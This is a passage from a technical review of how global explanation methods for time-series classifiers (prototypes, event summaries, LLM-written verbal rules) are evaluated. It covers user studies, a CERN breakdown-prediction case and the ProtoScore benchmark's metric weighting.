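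Obermair does not make clear whether a correct answer was one that matched the model's output or the true label. His formula uses the model's output, but his description of the survey mentions only the "right label". The difference hardly matters for the artificial data, where the classifier was 99.9% accurate, but on ECG200 it was 84.0% accurate. If participants matched the classifier on 75.8% of the heartbeats, they could have matched the true diagnosis on anywhere from about 60% to 92%. MSP is itself a classifier, so if Obermair scored the answers by his formula, the MSP group had to predict the output of a different model from the other two groups.

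The study had no group that went without an explanation and no group that saw randomly chosen recordings from each class. All three groups clearly learned something, since guessing gives 50%, but the study does not show how much of this was due to the way each method chose or generated its curves. Four arbitrary recordings with labels might have worked nearly as well as explanation by example.

#### How firm the ranking is

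Obermair did not run a hypothesis test. He calculated a 95% confidence interval for each proportion with the usual binomial formula,

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n},$$

and concluded that MAP's lead was significant because its interval, 79.3 ± 2.2, did not overlap with the others. The printed intervals are too narrow for the number of answers, however. With 810 answers for MAP and 690 for explanation by example, the formula gives 79.3 ± 2.8 and 73.8 ± 3.3, which overlap slightly.

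Two results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If all the answers were independent, the 5.5-point gap between MAP and explanation by example would have a standard error of 2.2 and be significant at the 5% level. But 30 answers from one person are not independent, since some people read curves better than others. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 29\rho$. A correlation of 0.05, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 points in people's true ability, raises the standard error to 3.4. The gap is then no longer significant, but the gap between MAP and MSP still is.

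The rules for excluding answers also affect the results. Obermair dropped participants who scored below 15 out of 30, to remove unreliable answers. A person who guesses every time has a 57% chance of scoring 15 or more, so this filter misses most guessers. It could also remove someone who tried hard but was misled by the curves, which is the harm a usefulness test should detect. Only two of the original 75 participants are missing from the main analysis, so the effect is probably small.

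The other rule was to count only each person's first survey. This was sensible because people who took another survey improved by 6.8% on ECG200 and 5.1% on the artificial data, gains about as large as the difference between MAP and explanation by example.

The study also used only one set of curves per method for each dataset. Another training run might have produced clearer MSP prototypes or blurrier MAP ones, and testing more participants would not reveal this. I therefore treat the study as good evidence that these MSP prototypes misled people, but weaker evidence that MAP is better than recorded examples in general.

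#### The automatic scores

Obermair also compared the methods on 12 datasets without participants. His main measure, representability, checks whether series that are neighbours in the data remain neighbours in the latent space. It turns the distances between series into probabilities $p(x_j|x_n)$ that are high for close neighbours, does the same for their codes $z$, and adds up the differences:

$$\phi = \sum_n \sum_j p(x_j|x_n)\,\log\frac{p(x_j|x_n)}{p(z_j|z_n)}.$$

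A score of 0 is perfect. A second version replaces the codes with the explanatory curve assigned to each series. MAP scored best on all 12 datasets with the codes. With the curves, which are what people see, MAP scored best on six datasets, explanation by example on four and MSP on two.

Neither formula uses the classifier's output, so these scores measure how well an explanation represents the data. They also did not predict which of the two weaker methods participants would do better with. On ECG200, the MSP curves scored better than the recorded examples (5.8 against 8.1, where lower is better), but participants did worse with them. On the artificial data, the two methods tied at 4.7, but participants were 9 points more accurate with the examples. Two datasets are too few to dismiss the scores, but they show that the scores cannot replace a test with people.

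### Explaining breakdowns in accelerator cavities

Obermair also used MAP to explain predictions of breakdowns in CERN's radio-frequency cavities. The data come from six months of operation of a test stand in 2018. *Explainable machine learning for breakdown prediction in high gradient rf cavities* (Obermair, Cartier-Michaud and colleagues, 2022) reports 124,505 healthy events and 479 breakdowns. Of the breakdowns, 229 were primary and 250 were follow-ups, which occurred within a minute of the previous breakdown.

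The models could barely predict primary breakdowns. The area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for random guessing, averaged 56.6% in cross-validation. For follow-up breakdowns it was 89.7%, and 91.1% on a separate test set. The 89.7% is the chance that a randomly chosen pulse before a follow-up breakdown gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy pulse, though the thesis's introduction calls it an accuracy. There are so many healthy pulses that even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,245 false alarms in this dataset, against at most 250 correct warnings.

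MAP's prototypes, together with SHAP scores, pointed to fluctuations in the emitted current at about 1.2 and 1.4 microseconds. Another researcher's thesis had linked fluctuations in this current to a higher probability of follow-up breakdowns. Obermair concludes that the model relies on a real precursor, not a bias in the recordings.

This is a specific feature that engineers can check against the physics, which is what they want from such an explanation. But the evidence is a case study that did not compare what engineers concluded from different explanations. The 2022 paper used recorded examples, and Obermair added the prototypes later, after he had developed MAP.

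### Forecasts and summaries of events

A person cannot easily draw the forecast that a model will make, so Eini Porat and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in their user study of INSIGHTS, which summarises a forecaster by selecting important and varied events. The 103 participants, mostly recruited from science and engineering programmes, each saw six examples of stock prices with a model's forecasts. They then answered four questions, each showing a price curve with three possible forecasts, and had to pick the one that came from the same model.

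The 49 people given INSIGHTS summaries chose correctly 77% of the time (95% confidence interval 71% to 83%), compared with 68% (62% to 74%) for the 54 people given summaries from ProtoDash, the older method for selecting examples. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.08, so it could well be due to chance.

Both groups got about 80% right on two of the questions, while the INSIGHTS group did 20% better on the other two. Eini Porat and colleagues suggest that varied examples help most when a question requires deeper understanding. That is plausible, but with only four questions it is easy to find such a pattern after seeing the results. The model was also very simple. It repeated the last observed price with some noise, so participants had only one behavior to discover. A network that behaves differently in calm and volatile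 markets would be a harder test of whether six examples are enough.

Eini Porat and colleagues also interviewed three intensive-care clinicians about a model that predicts heart rate. The clinicians saw summaries from INSIGHTS, ProtoDash and random selection, in random order. When they saw the INSIGHTS summaries, they commented on how the model handled oscillations, trends and sudden events. One noticed that the model relied heavily on the three most recent measurements, which matched a decay parameter in the model. This is a small but convincing success, because the researchers could check the observation against the model.

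A clinician who saw INSIGHTS first learned nothing more from the other summaries, whereas those who began with another summary still gained new insights when they reached INSIGHTS. The random summaries rarely prompted new insights. The clinicians called the model "good" and trustworthy whichever summary they saw, so their trust did not depend on having learned much about it.

### When more information helps

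*XAI for Time Series Classification* (Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of improving prototypes by adding information about what separates the classes, with discouraging results. The 65 volunteers were informatics students and researchers. One group saw three recorded prototypes per class. A second also saw counterfactuals, which are versions of a series changed just enough to switch the model's label. A third could also edit the curves and watch the label change. All then guessed the model's label for 10 new series from each of up to three datasets, without being able to look back at the prototypes.

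| What participants saw | Household power demand | Pedestrians in Chinatown | Car charging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Both, with editing | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |

Håvardstun and colleagues do not report a significance test, and individual scores varied widely, so the results are weak evidence that the additions did harm, but they show no benefit. Lack of time may be one reason, since all three groups spent about 15 minutes although the third had much more to explore. Håvardstun and colleagues also suggest that editing may have led people to abandon a useful rule of thumb. If a rule works for 80% of the series, someone who finds an exception may drop it and do worse, despite knowing more about the model.

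Predicting a model's answers is a different task from judging whether the model is any good. Participants were asked to imitate the car-charging classifier, but not to assess its quality. The classifier was right about whether a day fell on a weekend only 57% of the time. Always answering "weekday" would have been right about 74% of the time, because 269 of the 365 days were weekdays.

Verbal rules seem to help people more than extra curves, at least when the differences between classes are simple. In *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues (2026) gave a language model three labelled prototypes per class and asked it for short rules. For the Chinatown dataset, one rule was that series in class 1 stay very close to zero at the start. Twenty computer science graduate students and people with similar training then predicted a classifier's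 labels. Each saw prototypes alone for one dataset and prototypes with rules for the other, and the researchers balanced the order and which dataset came with rules.

| | Prototypes | Prototypes and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the classifier, Chinatown | 79.8% | 93.0% |
| Agreement with the classifier, ECG200 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Agreement with the classifier, both | 78.4% | 86.1% |
| Confidence, both (1 to 5) | 2.90 | 3.94 |

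Thirteen participants did better with rules, three did worse and four did equally well (p = 0.017). This test compares each participant only with themselves, so it doesn't treat answers from one person as independent. But the rules had an advantage, because Martí-Pérez and colleagues generated three sets per dataset and gave people the one that had worked best in a trial with a language model. A user who generates rules once may get a worse set, especially for ECG200, where the rules varied considerably between runs.

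The trial also shows that a language model is a poor substitute for participants. On UMD, an artificial dataset with three classes, the language model matched the classifier on only 38% of series when it saw prototypes alone, which is close to guessing. People in an earlier study, *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (2025), reached 96%. A researcher relying on the language model would have concluded that the prototypes were almost useless.

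### Easy to use and wrong about the model

On ECG200, the rules raised participants' confidence from 2.68 to 4.13 on the five-point scale, but their accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points. The rules described recovery after a valley as "slow" or "fast" and used words such as "often" and "tends to". Participants found them helpful but had trouble applying them to borderline cases. Martí-Pérez and colleagues warn that the rules could cause overconfidence where mistakes are costly.

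Satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the problem, because the rules also scored higher on perceived quality. In the INSIGHTS study, too, ratings improved more clearly than performance did. Participants found the INSIGHTS summaries more complete (p = 0.03) and the task less demanding (p = 0.04). These benefits matter to someone who has to read many summaries, but they do not show that participants understood the model better.

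High simulation accuracy can also be misleading. In the earlier example, the model reacts only to a calibration pulse, but every fault recording also contains a spike. A language model that compares the prototypes might write "a fault has a sharp spike". People could easily remember this rule and use it to predict the model's label correctly for every real recording, but the rule would be wrong about the model, which doesn't react to the spike.

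Counterfactual simulation could expose the error. A test that uses only real recordings cannot separate two patterns that always occur together, but researchers can remove the spike from a fault signal and leave the pulse. The model still classifies the altered signal as "fault", while a person who follows the rule answers "normal". None of the studies of prototypes, summaries and rules above tested people on altered series in this way. Håvardstun and colleagues let one group edit curves during training, but tested everyone on real recordings.

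A decision tree with 42 nodes might describe a model faithfully and still produce low forward simulation scores, because nobody can apply it in the time available. Forward simulation measures the explanation and the reader together, so a low score does not show which one is responsible.

### Different audiences

Obermair divided his participants by whether they had prior knowledge of machine learning:

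| Method | ECG200, with knowledge | ECG200, without | Artificial data, with knowledge | Artificial data, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 74.8% | 77.8% | 84.8% | 78.5% |
| Explanation by example | 65.6% | 71.3% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| MSP | 64.4% | 64.3% | 74.1% | 67.6% |

People without this knowledge did slightly better with recorded examples than with MAP on the artificial data. Obermair takes this as a sign that they prefer examples when prototypes look too abstract, but the difference is only 1.5 points between groups of about ten people. A more relevant comparison is MAP's advantage over examples in each audience, which was 5.8 points for people with the knowledge and −1.5 for people without it. This difference of 7.3 points has a standard error of about 6, even if we treat all answers as independent, so the study is too small to show that the two audiences need different methods.

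Experience with reading time-series plots may matter more than experience with machine learning. In the study of verbal rules, participants' accuracy correlated with their experience of reading such plots (0.51) but barely with their machine-learning experience (0.09). The first figure is imprecise because there were only 20 participants, but it makes sense because the task is to compare curves. Graduate students also benefited more from INSIGHTS than undergraduates did.

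Audiences also need explanations for different tasks. The intensive-care clinicians saw other vital signs next to each example, but to understand a particular forecast, they also wanted to know which measurements had influenced it. The idea of using the summaries to hand over patients at the end of a shift came up in two of the interviews. For that task, the selection of events matters more than the model. Håvardstun and colleagues describe customers of a Norwegian energy company who learn that their cars are charging abnormally. A customer needs something concrete to tell the repair shop, and a typical abnormal curve may be enough. An engineer deciding whether the classifier is safe to keep needs to know which part of the curve it uses.

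Obermair recommends MAP for experts on particle accelerators, with recorded examples as an alternative if the prototypes become too abstract. His participants came from relevant institutions, but they labelled heartbeats and artificial shapes, and he grouped them by their knowledge of machine learning. Accelerator engineers can recognise noise, known faults and impossible curves in signals from their own machines, so they may learn more from raw recordings than the participants could. Testing this would require engineers to predict a model's output for signals they work with.

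## How the criteria are combined into a comparison

A method can do well on one criterion and badly on another, so choosing a method means deciding how much each criterion counts. The most thorough attempt to combine criteria for time series is the ProtoScore benchmark, in which Monke and colleagues average nine scores into a total. MAP beats MSP on this total, but its lead depends heavily on one of the nine scores.

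### The Co-12 properties

Most of ProtoScore's criteria come from the "Co-12", a list of twelve properties of a good explanation proposed in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022). That review covered 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing, and 22% reported a test with people. Domain experts took part in 23% of those tests, or about 16 papers.

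| Property | Meaning | In ProtoScore |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is faithful to the model | Scored |
| Completeness | The explanation covers the model's reasoning and outputs | Omitted as satisfied by design |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get the same explanation | Scored |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Scored |
| Contrastivity | The explanation separates one outcome from another | Scored |
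| Covariate complexity | The features in the explanation are easy to understand | Scored |
| Compactness | The explanation is short | Scored |
| Composition | The presentation is clear | Omitted as identical for all prototype methods |
| Confidence | The explanation includes information about certainty | Scored |
| Context | The explanation fits the user's needs | Left to user studies |
| Coherence | The explanation agrees with background knowledge | Left to user studies |
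| Controllability | The user can correct or interact with the explanation | Omitted as not applicable |

Monke and colleagues add input completeness (their measure of coverage), the cohesion of the latent space, and the single total. Nauta and colleagues recommend several measures that together give a multi-dimensional view.

ProtoScore's reason for omitting completeness applies only to built-in prototypes, not to MAP's. ProtoScore does check how well the prototypes account for the model's outputs, but it calls this Correctness, whereas Nauta and colleagues list such checks under output-completeness. It does not test whether the prototypes reflect the model's actual reasoning.

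### The remaining scores

Two of the remaining scores use distances in the latent space. If $p_1, \dots, p_M$ are the prototypes, $z_i$ is the code of series $i$ and $p_{x_i}$ is the prototype nearest to it, then

$$CT = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert_2, \qquad CF = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z_i - p_{x_i}\rVert_2\right).$$

Contrastivity ($CT$) is the average distance between prototypes. It includes pairs from the same class, so two very different "fault" prototypes raise the score even if both lie close to a "normal" one. Confidence ($CF$) is high when series lie close to their nearest prototype; an average distance of 0.5 gives a score of 0.61. It does not measure whether the model is right as often as its stated probabilities imply, which is what most people would understand by confidence.

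Compactness depends only on the number of prototypes:

$$CP = e^{-0.08(M-1)}.$$

Four prototypes give a score of 0.79, six give 0.67 and ten give 0.49. Monke and colleagues chose the factor 0.08 so that ten prototypes would get a middling score.

The last two scores use the silhouette,

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is a point's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. If these are 1 and 4, $s$ is 0.75. Covariate complexity applies this formula to the prototypes, and cohesion of the latent space applies it to the cluster centres. A high covariate complexity score therefore means that the prototypes lie in well-separated clusters. It doesn't mean that a person can read the curves, since a jagged, noisy prototype can lie in the middle of a tight cluster.

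A silhouette can range from −1 to 1. Monke and colleagues may have rescaled it as $(s+1)/2$ to fit their range of 0 to 1, in which case 0.50 would mean no separation. The printed formula doesn't show whether they did, so it is unclear how to interpret MAP's cohesion of 0.50 or 0.51 on FordA and FordB.

### The ranking on ECG200

For each method, the table shows the range of each score across its five ECG200 models and the scores of the fifth model, which had the lowest validation loss.

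| Score | MAP, five models | MSP, five models | MAP, model 5 | MSP, model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.69–0.88 | 0.86–1.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Consistency | 0.28–0.46 | 0.37–0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Continuity | 0.97–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity | 0.30–0.43 | 0.33–0.49 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Covariate complexity | 0.65–0.69 | 0.50–0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Compactness | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
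| Confidence | 0.60–0.69 | 0.43–0.66 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Input completeness | 0.57–0.80 | 0.00–0.20 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Cohesion of the latent space | 0.63–0.66 | 0.39–0.73 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| **Total** | **0.65–0.68** | **0.56–0.64** | **0.66** | **0.61** |

Every MAP model has a higher total than every MSP model. But if we compare the two fifth models, each wins four criteria, and they tie on compactness. Different ways of combining the same nine scores give different winners:

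| Combination | MAP, model 5 | MSP, model 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all nine scores | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Median of all nine scores | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Mean without input completeness | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Mean of Correctness and Consistency | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Criteria won | 4 | 4 |

Equal weighting gives input completeness 11% of the total. If we lower its weight and share the rest equally among the other eight scores, MSP takes the lead once input completeness counts for less than about 3%. The result is similar when we average over all five models, with MAP leading by 0.66 to 0.59 when input completeness is included and tying at 0.66 when it is not.

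MAP's k-means centres give it an advantage on Input completeness, and MSP's smaller latent space may give it one on Consistency, so neither method's lead is secure. The two methods seem to have different strengths on ECG200, rather than MAP being better overall.

### What equal weights reward

Only one of the nine scores, Correctness, uses the classifier's predictions. The other eight describe the latent space or count the prototypes. If someone scrambled the weights of MAP's classifier but kept the autoencoder and prototypes, the prototypes would no longer explain the classifier, yet those eight scores would stay the same. For the fifth MAP model, the total could fall by at most 0.10, from 0.66 to 0.56.

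This problem occurs in practice. The two MAP models on FordA with perfect input completeness but chance-level output agreement each had a total of 0.61. The fifth MSP model on ECG200 had the same total, with an output agreement of 0.96.

Contrastivity as printed has no upper limit, so if a method's prototypes are widely spaced, this score could outweigh all the others in its average. Unless the published code corrects for scale, rescaling the latent space can also change the ranking without changing any prediction. Shrinking MSP's latent space to a tenth of its size would lower its Contrastivity from 0.38 to 0.04 but raise its Consistency, Continuity and Confidence to about 0.95, 0.98 and 0.95. Its total would rise from 0.61 to 0.67, just above MAP's.

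Compactness added 0.09 to every total on ECG200 because every model had four prototypes. If a user allowed MAP six prototypes and MSP four, MAP's total would fall by 0.01 because of a choice unrelated to the method.

Monke and colleagues observe that continuity and contrastivity tend to rise together, as do confidence and input completeness. Including both scores of a pair in an average gives double weight to what they have in common.

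### Other datasets and the outlier test

The table shows the average total over the four or five models trained with each method, recalculated from the individual scores. The models were trained for different lengths of time, so the averages include some models that had barely learned the task.

| Dataset | MAP, all scores | MSP, all scores | MAP, without input completeness | MSP, without input completeness |
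|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Wafer | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| SAWSINE | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| FordA | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| FordB | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

MAP still clearly leads on Wafer and SAWSINE when input completeness is excluded, so its advantage there does not come from that measure alone. On the other three datasets, the difference nearly disappears or reverses.

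Monke and colleagues report a best total of 0.76 for MAP on SAWSINE and Wafer, and conclude that prototype methods need further development. Combining the individual scores gives the same total for SAWSINE but only 0.73 for Wafer. The SAWSINE model that scored 0.76 was trained for 50 passes and had an output agreement of 0.99. A model trained for a single pass had an agreement of 0.74 but still totalled 0.75, mainly because its contrastivity was 0.70, compared with 0.30 for the 50-pass model.

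To test the benchmark itself, Monke and colleagues added noise to 3% of the series in SAWSINE. When they evaluated the original models on the altered data, Correctness, Continuity and Confidence each fell by at most 3 percentage points. Scores that don't depend on the evaluation data, such as compactness, stayed the same. The recalculated totals changed by no more than 0.02.

Retraining on the altered data had a much larger effect. One MSP model's Correctness dropped from 1.00 to 0.57, while another's rose from 0.51 to 0.98. Noise in 3% of the series is unlikely to explain changes in both directions, so most of the difference probably comes from variation between training runs.

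Monke and colleagues take the test as support for the benchmark because the scores mostly changed as expected. That seems right for small disturbances in the data, but the test doesn't show that ProtoScore can detect a bad explanation. A more demanding check would replace the prototypes with deliberately poor ones, or scramble the classifier as above, and measure how far the total score falls.

### Warnings about totals

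Monke and colleagues warn that a high total can hide a weakness in an important property such as Correctness. They consider Correctness and Consistency crucial in healthcare and finance, while someone exploring a dataset may care more about contrastivity. They suggest letting users set the weights in a future version.

They also warn that scores for underfitted models are hard to interpret, because such a model has not yet arranged the data into clear clusters. Some scores can even look better as a result. On Wafer, the MSP model trained for one pass had a classification loss of 0.37, compared with about 0.34 for a model that ignores the input and always outputs the training data's class proportions as its probabilities. The MSP model had learned almost nothing, but it scored 1.00 on both Correctness and Continuity and 0.63 in total. The MSP model trained longest had a loss of 0.00 and a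 total of only 0.58. Any table of explanation scores should therefore include the classifier's accuracy.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), which studies other kinds of explanation, also criticises averaging across metrics, because unbounded metrics and outliers can distort the result and because an average hides disagreement between metrics. It proposes using the median of standardised scores, ranking the methods, and reporting how much each method's rank varies. For the two fifth models on ECG200, the standard deviation of the ranks is 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two methods. Reporting this figure would show readers that the metrics disagree about which is better, which the total hides.

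More elaborate formulas still require a choice of weights. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) compares ways to combine quality metrics for local explanations and recommends a weighted sum or TOPSIS, which scores each option by how close it is to the best value on every criterion and how far it is from the worst. With equal weights on the raw ECG200 scores, TOPSIS gives MAP 0.75 and MSP 0.25. Without input completeness, MAP gets 0.45 and MSP 0.55. Because TOPSIS squares the differences, the one large gap, in input completeness, counts for even more than in a plain average.

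Before combining metrics, one can check whether they measure the same thing. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, does this by calculating how strongly the metrics' rankings correlate. Five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with each other, while two others showed no correlation with the rest. In an average of all seven, the five correlated metrics would determine most of the result.

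Even the formula for a metric can change a ranking. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compares "soft" and "hard" versions of metrics that measure how well an explanation matches different candidate ground truths. On the dataset where the two versions agreed most, Kendall's $\tau$ between them was 0.67. For a ranking of four items, this would mean one of the six pairs had switched order.

### Putting prototypes, masks and rules on one scale

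ProtoScore cannot compare MAP with ECLAD-ts or L2GTX, because most of its formulas require prototypes in a latent space. But every explanation in this report can be turned into a prediction of the model's output. Nauta and colleagues list agreement between such a prediction and the model's actual output as a way to evaluate prototypes, heatmaps and decision rules.

The conversion differs by method:

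- **Prototypes:** Give each series the label of its nearest prototype, or record its distance to every prototype.
- **Masks:** Record the share of the series that each concept covers. If a spike covers 5 of 100 time steps, its value is 0.05.
- **Event summaries:** Count the events in the series that match each event on the list.
- **Rules:** Apply them directly.

For the first three, each series becomes a short row of numbers. One can then train a small decision tree to predict the model's label from these rows and measure how well the tree agrees with the model on new series. *TSProto* (2025) takes a related approach, clustering important segments into prototypes and combining them with an interpretable surrogate model.

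The tree has to stay small, because a large one may combine concepts in ways a reader could not. A limit of four leaves, for instance, would allow rules such as "fault if the spike covers more than 2% of the series". It also helps to train a second tree, with the same size limit, on simple statistics such as each series' mean and maximum. If that tree agrees with the model on 85% of the series and the tree based on concepts agrees on 87%, the concepts have added little.

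An evaluator cannot use real recordings alone to separate patterns that always occur together, such as the calibration pulse and the spike. The test set should therefore also include signals in which the evaluator has replaced one of the two with filler, and it should use more than one kind of filler.

The common scale covers only fidelity and coverage. A mask may be easier to understand than a prototype with the same agreement, but only a test with people can show whether it is.

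### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of these methods would follow six rules:

1. **Explain the same trained model where possible.** MAP, ECLAD-ts and L2GTX can all explain one finished convolutional network. For MSP, which is itself a classifier, the evaluator should report its accuracy next to that of the other model.
2. **Use explanations of equal size.** Four prototypes, twenty concepts and a tree with 42 nodes make very different demands on a reader. If equal sizes are impractical, one can plot agreement against the number of prototypes, concepts or rules.
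3. **Vary the seeds of the model and the explainer separately.** Five models with five explainer runs each give 25 explanations per method.
4. **Include simple baselines.** One is always giving the model's most common label. For prototypes, another is a few randomly chosen recordings from each class.
5. **Keep some series for the final test.** ProtoScore takes as input the dataset on which the autoencoder and classifier were trained, which can flatter both. Choices such as the number of clusters also need data that the final test does not use.
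6. **Report each criterion separately and mark dominated methods.** One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

Dominance requires no weights, but it often leaves most comparisons undecided. Among the ten ECG200 models in ProtoScore, the fourth MAP model dominates the fifth, and no other model dominates another. These two tie on six scores, and the fourth is slightly better on the other three. Every other comparison between the ten depends on the weights. Dominance decides more comparisons when there are fewer criteria. On Correctness and Consistency alone, for example, the fifth MSP model dominates all five MAP models.

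The evaluator should choose the criteria and any minimum scores before seeing the results. An auditor might require a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.8 and then pick the most stable explanation that passes. The minimum prevents a high compactness score from making up for an explanation that is wrong about the model.

Results from one model and dataset may not carry over to others. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study in which the ranking of eight attribution methods varied markedly across architectures, datasets and evaluation settings. Rankings of global explanation methods could well vary in the same way, so the comparison should cover several architectures, datasets and settings.

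### Who ran the comparisons

Most of the existing comparisons come from the inventors of one of the methods:

| Comparison | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECLAD-ts, ECLAD, ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION | Inventors of ECLAD-ts | ECLAD-ts best overall |
| MAP, MSP and explanation by example, with 73 people | Inventor of MAP | MAP best |
| INSIGHTS and ProtoDash, with 103 people | Inventors of INSIGHTS | INSIGHTS ahead, not significantly |
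| ProtoTSNet and seven other classifiers | Inventors of ProtoTSNet | ProtoTSNet the most accurate with built-in explanations |
| MAP and MSP in ProtoScore | A separate group | MAP has higher totals |

This pattern can arise without bad faith, because inventors know how to tune their own method and tend to choose datasets and metrics that bring out the problem it solves. For example, Holzapfel and colleagues designed ECLAD-ts to separate channels, and one of their three artificial datasets requires this. Małkus and colleagues used 30 public datasets, which leaves less room for a favourable choice, but their comparison ranks classifiers by accuracy, not by the quality of their explanations. It would help to give each method the same number of tuning attempts and to ask the inventors of the competing methods to check the settings.

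ProtoScore is the main independent comparison of global explanations for time series, since Monke and colleagues invented neither MAP nor MSP. But it covers only two methods and, like Obermair's study, uses a version of MSP that differs from the original. An independent comparison can also still use measures that aren't neutral, such as input completeness.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) raises a similar issue for image classifiers. It applies 22 metrics to three networks and finds PIPNet the most interpretable and robust. The evaluation extends a framework by Nauta, who also co-developed PIPNet, so the metrics and PIPNet may be based on some of the same assumptions about what makes a good prototype, even though other researchers ran the tests.
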